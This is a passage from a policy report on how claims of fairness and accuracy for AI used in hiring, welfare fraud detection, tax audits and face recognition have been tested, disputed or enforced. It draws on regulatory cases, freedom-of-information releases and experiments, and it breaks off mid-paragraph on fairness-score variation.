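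The city's approach has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and treats algorithmic decisions as a priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. That should help the city enforce Local Law 144, though more staff alone will not remove employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them.

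### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

Levine previously ran the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. In December 2024 the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software lets people unlock home security systems.

From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision's website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces". The company also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The complaint, FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, set these claims against the available evidence:

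| Claim | Evidence in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Among the most accurate on the market | Outside the top 100 algorithms in NIST's tests, on the rate of missed matches |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| Zero gender or racial bias | NIST found that error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the company had no testing that supported the claim |
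| Photos and videos cannot fool it | The company's tests were insufficient and did not compare demographic groups |

IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. It could truthfully have advertised that "NIST has tested our software for demographic differences", but it got into trouble because it claimed a result.

The FTC charged that IntelliVision's claims about accuracy and training were false or misleading. It charged that the claims about bias were either false or misleading, or unsubstantiated when the company made them. The substantiation rule requires advertisers to have adequate evidence before they make a claim. This puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, so the FTC did not need to prove that the software was biased.

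*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains how the rule applies to the vague word "bias" without defining it. The word might mean unequal error rates, discriminatory intent or careless development. IntelliVision had not specified which it meant, so it had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations". A consumer could reasonably expect equal rates of false positives and false negatives, and the software did not have them.

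Ferguson's approach makes a vague claim riskier than a precise one. A company that advertises "no bias" needs evidence for several meanings of the phrase, while a company that advertises "a gap of under 1 percentage point in false matches between men and women" needs evidence only for that gap. Public bodies usually have the opposite incentive, because a vague statement gives critics less to disprove.

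The settlement bars IntelliVision from making any claim about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. According to the FTC's order, the company must document:

- the date, method and results of each test
- the number and source of the images, and of the people in them
- any changes to the images, such as different lighting
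- any demographic or skin-tone information it collected
- anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results".

The last item is especially useful because it stops the company from keeping only its best test. The list would supply much of what an outsider needs to check a bias claim, but it leaves out the software version and a threshold set in advance. The FTC can demand the records within ten days, but IntelliVision does not have to publish them, so customers still have to trust the company or the regulator.

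The order includes no fine, and IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The commissioners approved the final version 5–0 in January 2025. The order lasts 20 years, and Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* lists it as in force.

A later FTC could still cancel the IntelliVision order. In December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed the FTC to review all its final orders for undue burdens on AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC reasoned that a technology should not be condemned merely because people could misuse it. That reasoning would not apply to IntelliVision's case, which was about the company's own advertising.

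### Pieces Technologies and its error rates

A precise number can also be hard to interpret. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of under 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement generated by AI.

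The two rates are the same number written differently, and it is unclear from the labels how a critical error differs from a severe one. The number of errors also depends on what Pieces counted. The company had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, fewer than about 54 summaries would contain a severe error. If it is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences, there could be almost 1,080 severe errors.

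Such a low rate is also difficult to prove. Suppose a tester checks summaries at random and finds no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the tester needs to check about 300,000 summaries. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A company could check the summaries with software, but it would then need to know how many errors the software misses.

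In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might violate the state's deceptive trade practices law. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces signed an agreement requiring it to either clearly disclose what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosing the definition would show whether the rate counts summaries or sentences, but would not prove that the rate is correct.

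Pieces denies any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It paid no money under the settlement. No court ruled on the figures, so the case does not establish the software's true error rate. The agreement runs for five years, until 2029, unless the attorney general rescinds it, which the company could request after one year.

Hospitals have doctors and technical staff who can question a vendor, but the public challenge to these figures came from the state. Government agencies buying AI are in a similar position to hospitals, and some have less expertise.

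### Whether a fixed metric invites gaming

A common objection to rules like Local Law 144 is that firms will improve the required number without treating people more fairly. For example, an employer could choose the best-qualified 30% of male applicants and a random 30% of female applicants. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but the employer would reject many of the strongest women while choosing weaker ones.

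The metric can also fail to reflect the decision that matters. For tools that score candidates, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these include 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

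A fixed metric can also narrow attention. Local Law 144 audits do not cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 60 could still produce excellent ratios for sex and race. Wright and colleagues note that the first algorithmic hiring case the EEOC settled, in 2023, involved software that automatically screened out older applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports that Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to automate Local Law 144 audits, also found problems with the groups, metrics and data.

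These are good reasons to choose the metric carefully, but they do not show that letting each employer choose would be better. An employer with that freedom can try several measures and report the most flattering one. The clearest distortions in New York also did not depend on the impact ratio. Employers decided whether the law applied to them, and some declined to post audits they had paid for. Both practices could also occur under a rule that let employers choose their own measure.

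The common metric even helped expose the problem. Every audit used the same ratio, which made it much easier for researchers to compare the nearly spotless public results with what auditors saw in private.

Wright and colleagues could not tell whether employers or auditors manipulated the figures they did publish. They cite studies of air pollution in which both regulated firms and outside auditors reported false data, so an independent audit does not guarantee accurate figures. A pass mark would give employers who score just below it more reason to cheat. Wright and colleagues still suggest one, even if the number is arbitrary, because the current law makes it safer to hide a bad result than to fix the tool.

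A city could reduce all these problems by requiring a few metrics instead of one, including the selection rate at the actual cut-off, and by publishing the counts behind them. It could also cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score, as Wright and colleagues recommend. They also recommend requiring employers to file their audits in a common repository. If every such tool had to be audited, a missing audit would be evidence of a violation.

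### Whether either approach could bind a government agency

Wright and colleagues describe Local Law 144 as covering New York City's agencies as well as private employers, so the city already applies a fixed metric to some of its own hiring. It is less strict about its other AI. City & State reported in August 2026 that the state Comptroller had found some of the city's AI risk assessments to be "consultative or voluntary", and that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they used.

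A legislature could extend the approach to benefits or policing, but the law would have to require error rates instead of selection rates and make agencies collect the random samples needed to calculate them.

The FTC's advertising rule doesn't cover statements by federal agencies, but it does cover the companies that sell to them. That could help, since agencies often repeat their vendors' claims, as Essex Police did. An agency could also copy the record-keeping list from the IntelliVision order into its contracts and require the vendor to hand over the records.

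The closest equivalent for statements by the agencies themselves is the Information Quality Act, a US law passed in 2000. It directs OMB to issue guidelines on the quality and objectivity of information that federal agencies publish. Someone affected by inaccurate information can ask the agency to correct it and appeal within the agency if it refuses. An entry in an AI inventory could plausibly count as information the law covers.

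Suppose the benefits agency publishes a gap of 2 points between age groups, and a claimants' group obtains records showing that the gap was 5. The group could request a correction and attach the records. If the agency had said only that the system was "tested for bias", the group would have a harder time, because that may be literally true. It could argue that the statement is incomplete without the results, since the guidelines also expect information to be complete. But the agency would be the first to judge that argument, and unlike IntelliVision, it would not have to substantiate every reasonable reading of its statement.

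A court would probably not help the group much. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Muslim Advocates v. U.S. Department of Justice et al* that the act does not expressly provide for judicial review or give people a right to sue. By 2021 no court had found an agency's actions under the act reviewable, according to the Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank that wanted stronger enforcement. The guidelines also exclude press releases, and a federal appeals court upheld that exclusion in *Harkonen v. United States Department of Justice* (2015). An agency could therefore announce in a press release that its AI is unbiased and avoid the correction process.

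People rarely use the process. GAO examined 30 agencies and found that they had reported 87 correction requests for fiscal years 2010 through 2014. Three agencies received 61 of them, and 14 posted none.

Congress could make the act more useful for AI by requiring agencies to hold test results for any claim they publish about accuracy or bias, and by letting inspectors general check those results. An agency could respond by making no claims, just as a company can avoid the FTC's rule by not advertising a result, so Congress would also have to require agencies to publish certain results. Until then, a correction request is at least easy to try. Agencies must post each request and their formal response online, so even a refusal would leave a public record of the request for evidence and the agency's answer.

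## Government systems whose test results became public

A claimants' group can only ask an agency to correct a figure if it has better figures of its own. Outsiders have obtained such figures for a few government systems. A British department released an analysis under freedom of information law, a Dutch city tested whether its own promise held, journalists obtained another city's software, and the US tax agency let researchers use its records.

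### The British model for benefit advances

Since May 2022 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is a loan to cover the wait for the first payment, which can take up to six weeks. The model, a real version of the invented fraud flag, scores each request and refers the riskiest to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay.

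For two years DWP described its safeguards in public but not its results. A minister told parliament in October 2023 that the department always had "appropriate safeguards" for using data. A committee of MPs concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP responded by promising to publish an analysis of bias, according to *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, by the legal charity Public Law Project. The department's next annual report, in July 2024, again described the safeguards only in general terms, as the charity complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

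The first results came out through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* described an 11-page internal analysis from February 2024. The analysis found statistically significant disparities in whom the model referred and in what staff then decided, for every characteristic DWP had analysed: age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP concluded that these did not amount to "any immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment", partly because a person always makes the decision. It had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but had no immediate concerns about those either because, DWP reasoned, the safeguards apply to everyone.

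DWP therefore reached the same conclusion about groups for which it had found disparities and groups it had never tested, so probably no test result would have changed that conclusion. It also blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model referred more often, and by how much.

Access depended a good deal on persistence. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 information requests about DWP's fraud software and found that the department had fully answered seven. The department refused to give two people the February 2024 analysis, then released it to a third. Some requesters got documents only after complaining to the information regulator, while others who asked for the same documents and accepted a refusal got nothing.

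DWP's usual reason for not publishing was that fraudsters could use the information. Andrew Western, a minister, gave a similar reason in December 2024 for withholding the model's equality impact assessment. The worry is reasonable for a list of the answers that raise a score, but less convincing for results by age and nationality, which DWP itself published seven months later.

### What DWP's figures show

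DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP gave two ratios comparing each group with a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred the groups' requests (the selection rate, in the terms used earlier), and the second compares how often those referrals were correct (precision). DWP counted a referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

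| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
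| People reporting an illness | Everyone else | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP borrowed the four-fifths rule and called any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". The figure of 49 stands out most, but it is the least reliable because people over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 matter more. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be right.

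The table also undermines an earlier official explanation. In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that pre-launch tests had shown some bias towards older claimants, and said this was expected because fraudsters tend to say they are over 25 to get a larger payment. If that explained the referrals of people over 45, staff should have found plenty of fraud among them, but they found proportionally less.

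DWP treated a result as good if both ratios moved in the same direction. This is sensible up to a point, since a group whose requests contain more fraud should have more referrals. But couples passed this test even though their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as single claimants'.

DWP published ratios without the underlying rates, so nobody outside can calculate the false positive rates. A reader can still work out something close. Let p be the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. Then the share of a group's requests that the model wrongly refers, relative to the comparison group's share, is:

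referral ratio × (1 − correct-referral ratio × p) ÷ (1 − p)

For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio of wrongful referral rates is at least 2.8 for any value of p, and 3.3 if p is 30%. For non-UK nationals it is at least 2.27. For couples it rises above 1 once p exceeds about 21%, so the model may wrongly refer couples more often than single people, although DWP called this comparison good.

DWP admitted that the model was working less well than expected for older claimants and promised to retrain it. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model in use. DWP had set a threshold for when a gap was notable but not for when it caused more than minimal concern, so a ratio of 28 would not have contradicted its conclusion any more than 2.8 did.

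In its defence, DWP said that the median extra wait for an honest claimant whom the model refers is one day. This outcome claim suggests that most wrong referrals do limited harm, though the median does not measure the longest waits. DWP also designed the human check better than many agencies do. Staff do not know that a request came from the model, and they receive a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. They are therefore less likely to refuse someone just because the model flagged the request, which makes their decisions a better reference outcome.

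Age was the only characteristic in the analysis that DWP accepted as legally protected. Too few of the referred claimants had filled in the optional equality questionnaire for DWP to use the answers. DWP also wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, although the act defines race as including nationality and DWP's own February 2024 analysis had counted it as protected.

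DWP's claim about effectiveness is easier to check because the department published its method. It compared the share of fraud among high-risk requests with the share in a control sample, and found the model 2.9 times more effective. The control sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the figure could not exceed 2, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. DWP may have meant that it sampled the same percentage of each kind, which would make 2.9 possible.

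### What DWP disclosed next

In December 2025 DWP added an entry, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, to the UK's algorithm register. In it, DWP repeated the phrase about minimal concerns and withheld the model's version, architecture and training data. DWP wrote that it retrains the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but did not say whether it had done so since July. Because the version is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the published ratios describe the model now in use.

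The same month, the department's top official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is roughly one refusal for every 600 advances DWP pays. Yet DWP had claimed in both its fairness assessment and the register that the model contributed to "more than halving" advances fraud.

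| Period | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|
| 18 months covered by a 2020 audit | £100–150 million |
| 2021–22 | £20–85 million |
| 2024–25 | £0–60 million |

The second estimate is for a year that ended before the model went live, so other controls probably explain most of the fall up to then. The last two ranges overlap, and DWP changed its definition of fraud after the first. "Contributed to" would still be true if the model accounted for 2% of the improvement. When a trade publication asked whether the savings had covered the cost of the software, DWP did not clarify, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In July 2026 DWP wrote to the committee again about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee released the letter in September (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

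The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the regulator that protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, has also looked at the model. It closed its inquiry without further action in August 2026 (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). Classified information from DWP had persuaded the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage.

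The first of these findings fits DWP's table, since a model that never receives a person's nationality can still refer foreigners more often. The second is harder to reconcile with a referral ratio of 2.27. EU citizens may do better than other non-UK nationals, or the IMA may have decided that a one-day delay is not a disadvantage. The IMA published no figures, so outsiders have to trust it as well as DWP.

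DWP is meanwhile extending its use of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with the familiar assurance that staff will make all the decisions. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported that internal documents show disparities in several of DWP's other pilot models too. The head of Universal Credit has been more candid than DWP was in its written assurances, saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters", according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*.

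A fraud model must treat some requests as riskier than others, but DWP has not published a useful limit on how many honest people in each group the model may stop for each fraud it finds.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more to make it possible to prove its own claim wrong. Dutch authorities had already wrongly accused many people of benefit fraud with the help of algorithms, and the city wanted to show it could do better. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed a closer look. According to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the newspaper Trouw's account, the aim was to protect vulnerable applicants, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

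The city kept the model fairly simple, with 15 pieces of information about each application. It also consulted a council that represents people on benefits. Council members named variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was shocked to learn that the city planned to score every applicant (Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*).

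In its public register, the City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach. It said it had analysed the algorithm for bias, with favourable results on "almost all sensitive characteristics", including age, country of birth and nationality. It also promised to decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam. The pilot would test the claim of equal treatment on real applications, and the city could still stop afterwards.

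The most important measure was how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. An early version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, by the futurist Mark, reports that in the live pilot in 2023, the errors fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and women instead.

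An invented example shows how reweighting can do this. Suppose the city's records contain 1,000 past investigations:

| | Problem found | No problem found | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 foreign nationals | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 800 Dutch nationals | 320 | 480 | 40% |

A model trained on these records will tend to rate foreign nationals as riskier. To correct for this, the developers can give each foreign national with a problem a weight of 0.73 and each Dutch national with a problem a weight of 1.1, then adjust the weights for people without a problem so that both groups have the overall problem rate of 44%. A model trained on the weighted records tends to give foreign nationals lower risk ratings than before and Dutch nationals higher ones.

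The correction is right only if the records overstate the difference between later foreign and Dutch applicants by exactly the amount it removes. The records cover people the city chose to investigate, not a random sample of applicants. If new foreign and Dutch applicants differ less than the old records suggest, or differ in other ways, the weights can shift the errors too far towards the Dutch group. Weights chosen for nationality can also shift errors between men and women. Because the pilot was short, some of the change may also have been due to chance.

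The city ended the project in late 2023, and accounts differ on why. openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, reports that the pilot gave positive results on the chosen metrics and that the city council's concerns led to the decision. Pulitzer Center likewise reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought promising early results had vindicated the approach. Journalists put more weight on the new bias. Both accounts could be right if the model did well on some measures but badly on the one the public cared about.

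Smart Check is still the closest known case of a government testing its own public claim of fairness, finding it false and giving up the system. Had the city claimed only to have "analysed the algorithm for bias", de Koning's colleagues would have found it much easier to argue for a second version. Ending the project left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and their choices may also be biased.

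### Rotterdam, where nobody had tested

Rotterdam had used a more elaborate model to rank people already on benefits for investigation. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency admitted to the same outlet that it had never audited its own model for bias.

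Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained Rotterdam's model through information requests and published its analysis with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The city had trained the model on about 12,700 past investigations, using 315 inputs that included caseworkers' judgements of people's appearance and how well they spoke Dutch. The journalists had the software itself, so they could test it in ways that an ordinary reader of a register cannot. They changed one answer at a time to see how the score changed, and they compared the scores of whole groups. Being a woman, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch could each move a person up the ranking.

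The journalists could therefore show who was more likely to be investigated and which inputs raised their chances. They could not show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city had no findings on people it never investigated.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after criticism from the city's own audit office, before the journalists' work could influence the decision. Their work showed how much an outsider can learn from a model that the city had never tested for bias. Amsterdam's developers tested for bias before and during their pilot and found their problem while the system was still an experiment.

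### How researchers measured race in US tax audits

The IRS, the US tax agency, does not ask taxpayers for their race or use race to select people for audit, so it could truthfully call its selection race-blind. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the results were also equal across races. The team, which included researchers from Stanford and the US Treasury, had access to about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

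The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Using such estimates can distort the measured gap, so they calculated it in two ways, one that should be too low and one that should be too high.

Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 taxpayers each. In the first, everyone has a 20% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 520 people. In the second, everyone has an 80% chance, and the IRS audits 1,280.

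One method divides the audits by probability. It assigns Black taxpayers 20% of the first 520 audits and 80% of the other 1,280, for a total of 1,128 audits among an expected 100,000 people, or 1.13%. The rate for everyone else is 0.67%, a gap of 0.46 percentage points.

The other method extends a straight line through the audit rates, which rise from 0.52% to 1.28% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%. At probabilities of 0% and 100%, the line gives audit rates of 0.27% and 1.53%, a gap of 1.27 percentage points.

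The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second is that, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. The researchers checked both conditions on taxpayers they could match to North Carolina's voter records, where people state their race.

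Using the real data, Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and Black claimants were not audited more simply because they owed more. In simulations, choosing the audits that would recover the most unpaid tax did not raise audit rates for Black claimants, but trying to minimise audits that find nothing, or concentrating on wrongly claimed credits, did. The disparity therefore came partly from what the IRS had decided to look for.

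The IRS did not dispute the main finding. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits, and would change how it selected them. This is among the clearest cases of a measured disparity leading an agency to change its practice. Repeating the calculation on later audits could show whether the change narrowed the gap.

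### Face recognition in the laboratory and the street

Face recognition is unusual because the US government routinely publishes test results for it. NIST runs companies' algorithms on large sets of official photographs and publishes the results under each company's name. Its results contradicted claims by Essex Police and IntelliVision.

NIST's main study of demographic differences, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The photographs came from applications for visas and immigration benefits, border crossings and police arrests. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. They were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men. Missed matches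 varied less, usually by a factor below three.

The differences also depended heavily on the algorithm. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Some algorithms that search a whole list of faces showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. It is therefore too general to call face recognition as a whole biased or fair.

The Department of Homeland Security tests a larger part of the process, including the camera. In a study for the department, Cook, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2019) had 363 volunteers use 11 commercial systems. Volunteers with darker skin tended to have slower transactions and weaker matches, but the effect was much smaller with better cameras. In a later test with 582 volunteers, the typical combination of camera and software identified 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them. The best combination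 identified 100% and 96%.

All these people stood or walked in front of a camera in a test centre, but an agent using ICE's Mobile Fortify app may be photographing someone at night who is turning away. A passport photograph is also a poor guide to the images a police camera will capture in a crowd.

The chance of a false alert also depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and a police force compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alert is about 1% per passer-by. For a group with a false match rate ten times as high, it is about 9.5%.

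Police also choose the threshold, the watchlist and the camera locations, and officers decide how to respond to an alert. NIST cannot test any of this. Its results can disprove a vendor's claim that an algorithm has no demographic differences and help a buyer rule out poor products. A police force making a claim about its own error rates has to measure them where it uses the system, for instance by sending volunteers of different ages and ethnicities past its cameras.

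### What made the checks possible

| System | How the evidence came out | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| DWP's advances model | An information request, then publication after pressure from MPs | Underlying rates, number of people and model version |
| Smart Check | The city's register and pilot, and journalists' analysis | A larger trial |
| Rotterdam's model | Information requests by journalists | The truth about people whom the city never investigated |
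| US tax audits | A research partnership | The tax returns, which are confidential |
| Face recognition | Routine government testing | Error rates in actual use |

Legal access gave outsiders the most independence, but it was slow, and DWP could still redact the important figures. The tax researchers had far better data than any journalist could get, but only because the government gave them access, and an agency can refuse the next team. Voluntary publication is the cheapest route and the easiest to stop. Amsterdam could have stopped publishing at any point before the pilot.

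Each agency's response depended less on how the results became public than on what the agency had committed to. Amsterdam had promised to judge the pilot, and it ended the project. DWP had made no specific commitment, and it kept the model while promising to retrain it. The IRS is a partial exception, since it had set no limit in advance but still changed its audits. A ratio of at least 2.9, calculated from the agency's own records with the help of government researchers, was hard to dismiss.

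These cases cannot show how common large gaps are, because nobody chose them at random. Journalists look for systems they already suspect, and they are drawn to welfare fraud systems because a wrong accusation can ruin someone's life. A system that works well and harms nobody seldom makes the news. There is also a bias in the other direction, because agencies can keep bad results private, as New York employers appear to have done, and companies choose whether to send their algorithms to NIST.

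Britain shows how little of the government's AI use and testing may be public. Currie and Spring counted at least five risk-scoring models at DWP alone, but the only bias analysis among the documents they collected was the one from February 2024. MPs reported that the UK register had 125 entries early in 2026, 11 of which mentioned fraud, and that the responsible department knew the register was incomplete (Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*).

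An auditor could get a better estimate by drawing systems at random from a complete list and testing each one. If none of 30 sampled systems showed a gap above an agreed limit, and the tests were large enough to detect one, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the systems on the list had such a gap. No government has published a study like this, and most do not yet have a complete list.

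## Experiments on how testing choices change the result

An auditor who picks systems at random still has to choose the test cases for each one, the groups to compare, the cut-off, the wording of any instructions to the software, and which results to leave out. Several recent experiments varied these choices, and they show how far a tester could move a published figure without writing anything untrue.

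### Eight setups with nearly the same accuracy

Yorke had GPT-4o, now an old model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions put to the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, using eight setups that a government analyst might reasonably choose. In the default setup, the model received full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. In others, Yorke left out the examples, asked the model to reason first, mentioned the historical period or let the model answer in free text. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the human coders.

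Accuracy across the eight setups ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different setups. In one of these questions, an MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five setups labelled it law and crime, as the human coders had, and three labelled it social welfare. International affairs also overtook government operations as the most common topic in three of the eight setups. An agency could truthfully report "about 70% accuracy" for any of them, but the choice of setup would affect what it told ministers.

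Some of this variation was random. When Yorke ran the default setup five times without changing anything, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The other setups disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

Yorke then kept only the 908 questions on which all eight setups agreed. The default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. An agency could defend the higher figure if it sent the disputed questions to staff, since 79.0% would then be the software's accuracy on the questions it handled alone. But the agency would have to disclose that it had left out about a quarter of the questions, including half of those on public lands.

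The setup also determined how much work a human reviewer would get. Yorke applied one rule throughout, flagging any answer with a confidence score below 0.99.

| Setup | Answers flagged for review | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

Across all eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The claim "Staff review all uncertain outputs" would be true at either extreme, but at 0.9% the review would catch almost nothing. That low figure may partly come from how Yorke extracted the scores, because when the model reasons before answering, the score may describe a word in the reasoning instead of the final label.

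The experiment has other limits. Yorke ran 17 setups in April 2026 but lost the raw outputs when the cloud environment storing them was deleted. Labels and scores survived for only eight setups. The five repeat runs took place in September, using a model name that did not specify a dated version. The provider could have changed the model in between, so some of the differences that appear to come from the setups may come from changes to the model. Yorke also tested only one model on one task, and sorted questions by topic, which does not show whether the model treats groups of people differently.

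### What UK and EU documents leave to the tester

Yorke then checked whether the 37 policy documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from EU institutions, dealt with these problems.

| Choice | What the documents ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and pass mark | The EU AI Act requires metrics and thresholds set in advance for high-risk systems. The UK's AI Playbook asks for objective measures | Which metric, and what value |
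| Repeated runs | A guide from six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The AI Act requires consistent performance | How much disagreement is too much |
| Leaving out disputed cases | Nothing specific in the passages Yorke compared | Whether to report the exclusions |
| Human review | Competent reviewers with authority to intervene. UK guidance describes sending them uncertain outputs | How to measure uncertainty |

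The AI Act's requirement to set thresholds in advance is the most useful of these, but providers choose the thresholds and, for many high-risk systems, also assess their own compliance.

The UK's testing framework for the public sector gives an example of a pass mark, under which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If an agency applied that mark to agreement with the human coders, Yorke's default setup would fail by more than 10 points on all the questions and by one point with the disputed ones removed. A tester under pressure might reach the mark by dropping a few more questions. The UK documents seldom specify what should happen after a failed check, whereas the AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to suspend them under certain risk conditions.

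These findings cover what the documents require, and agencies may do more or less in practice. AI tools helped code the passages. Yorke checked every entry but did not report how often a second human coder would have agreed.

### How far fairness scores can move

In an early demonstration, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (*One Model Many Scores*, 2023) built 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, varying choices such as how to group ages and incomes and how to split the data for training and testing. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying whether they compared racial groups separately or merged all minorities into one, whether they kept or dropped small groups, and whether they used all the data or only part of it, such as the data from Los Angeles.

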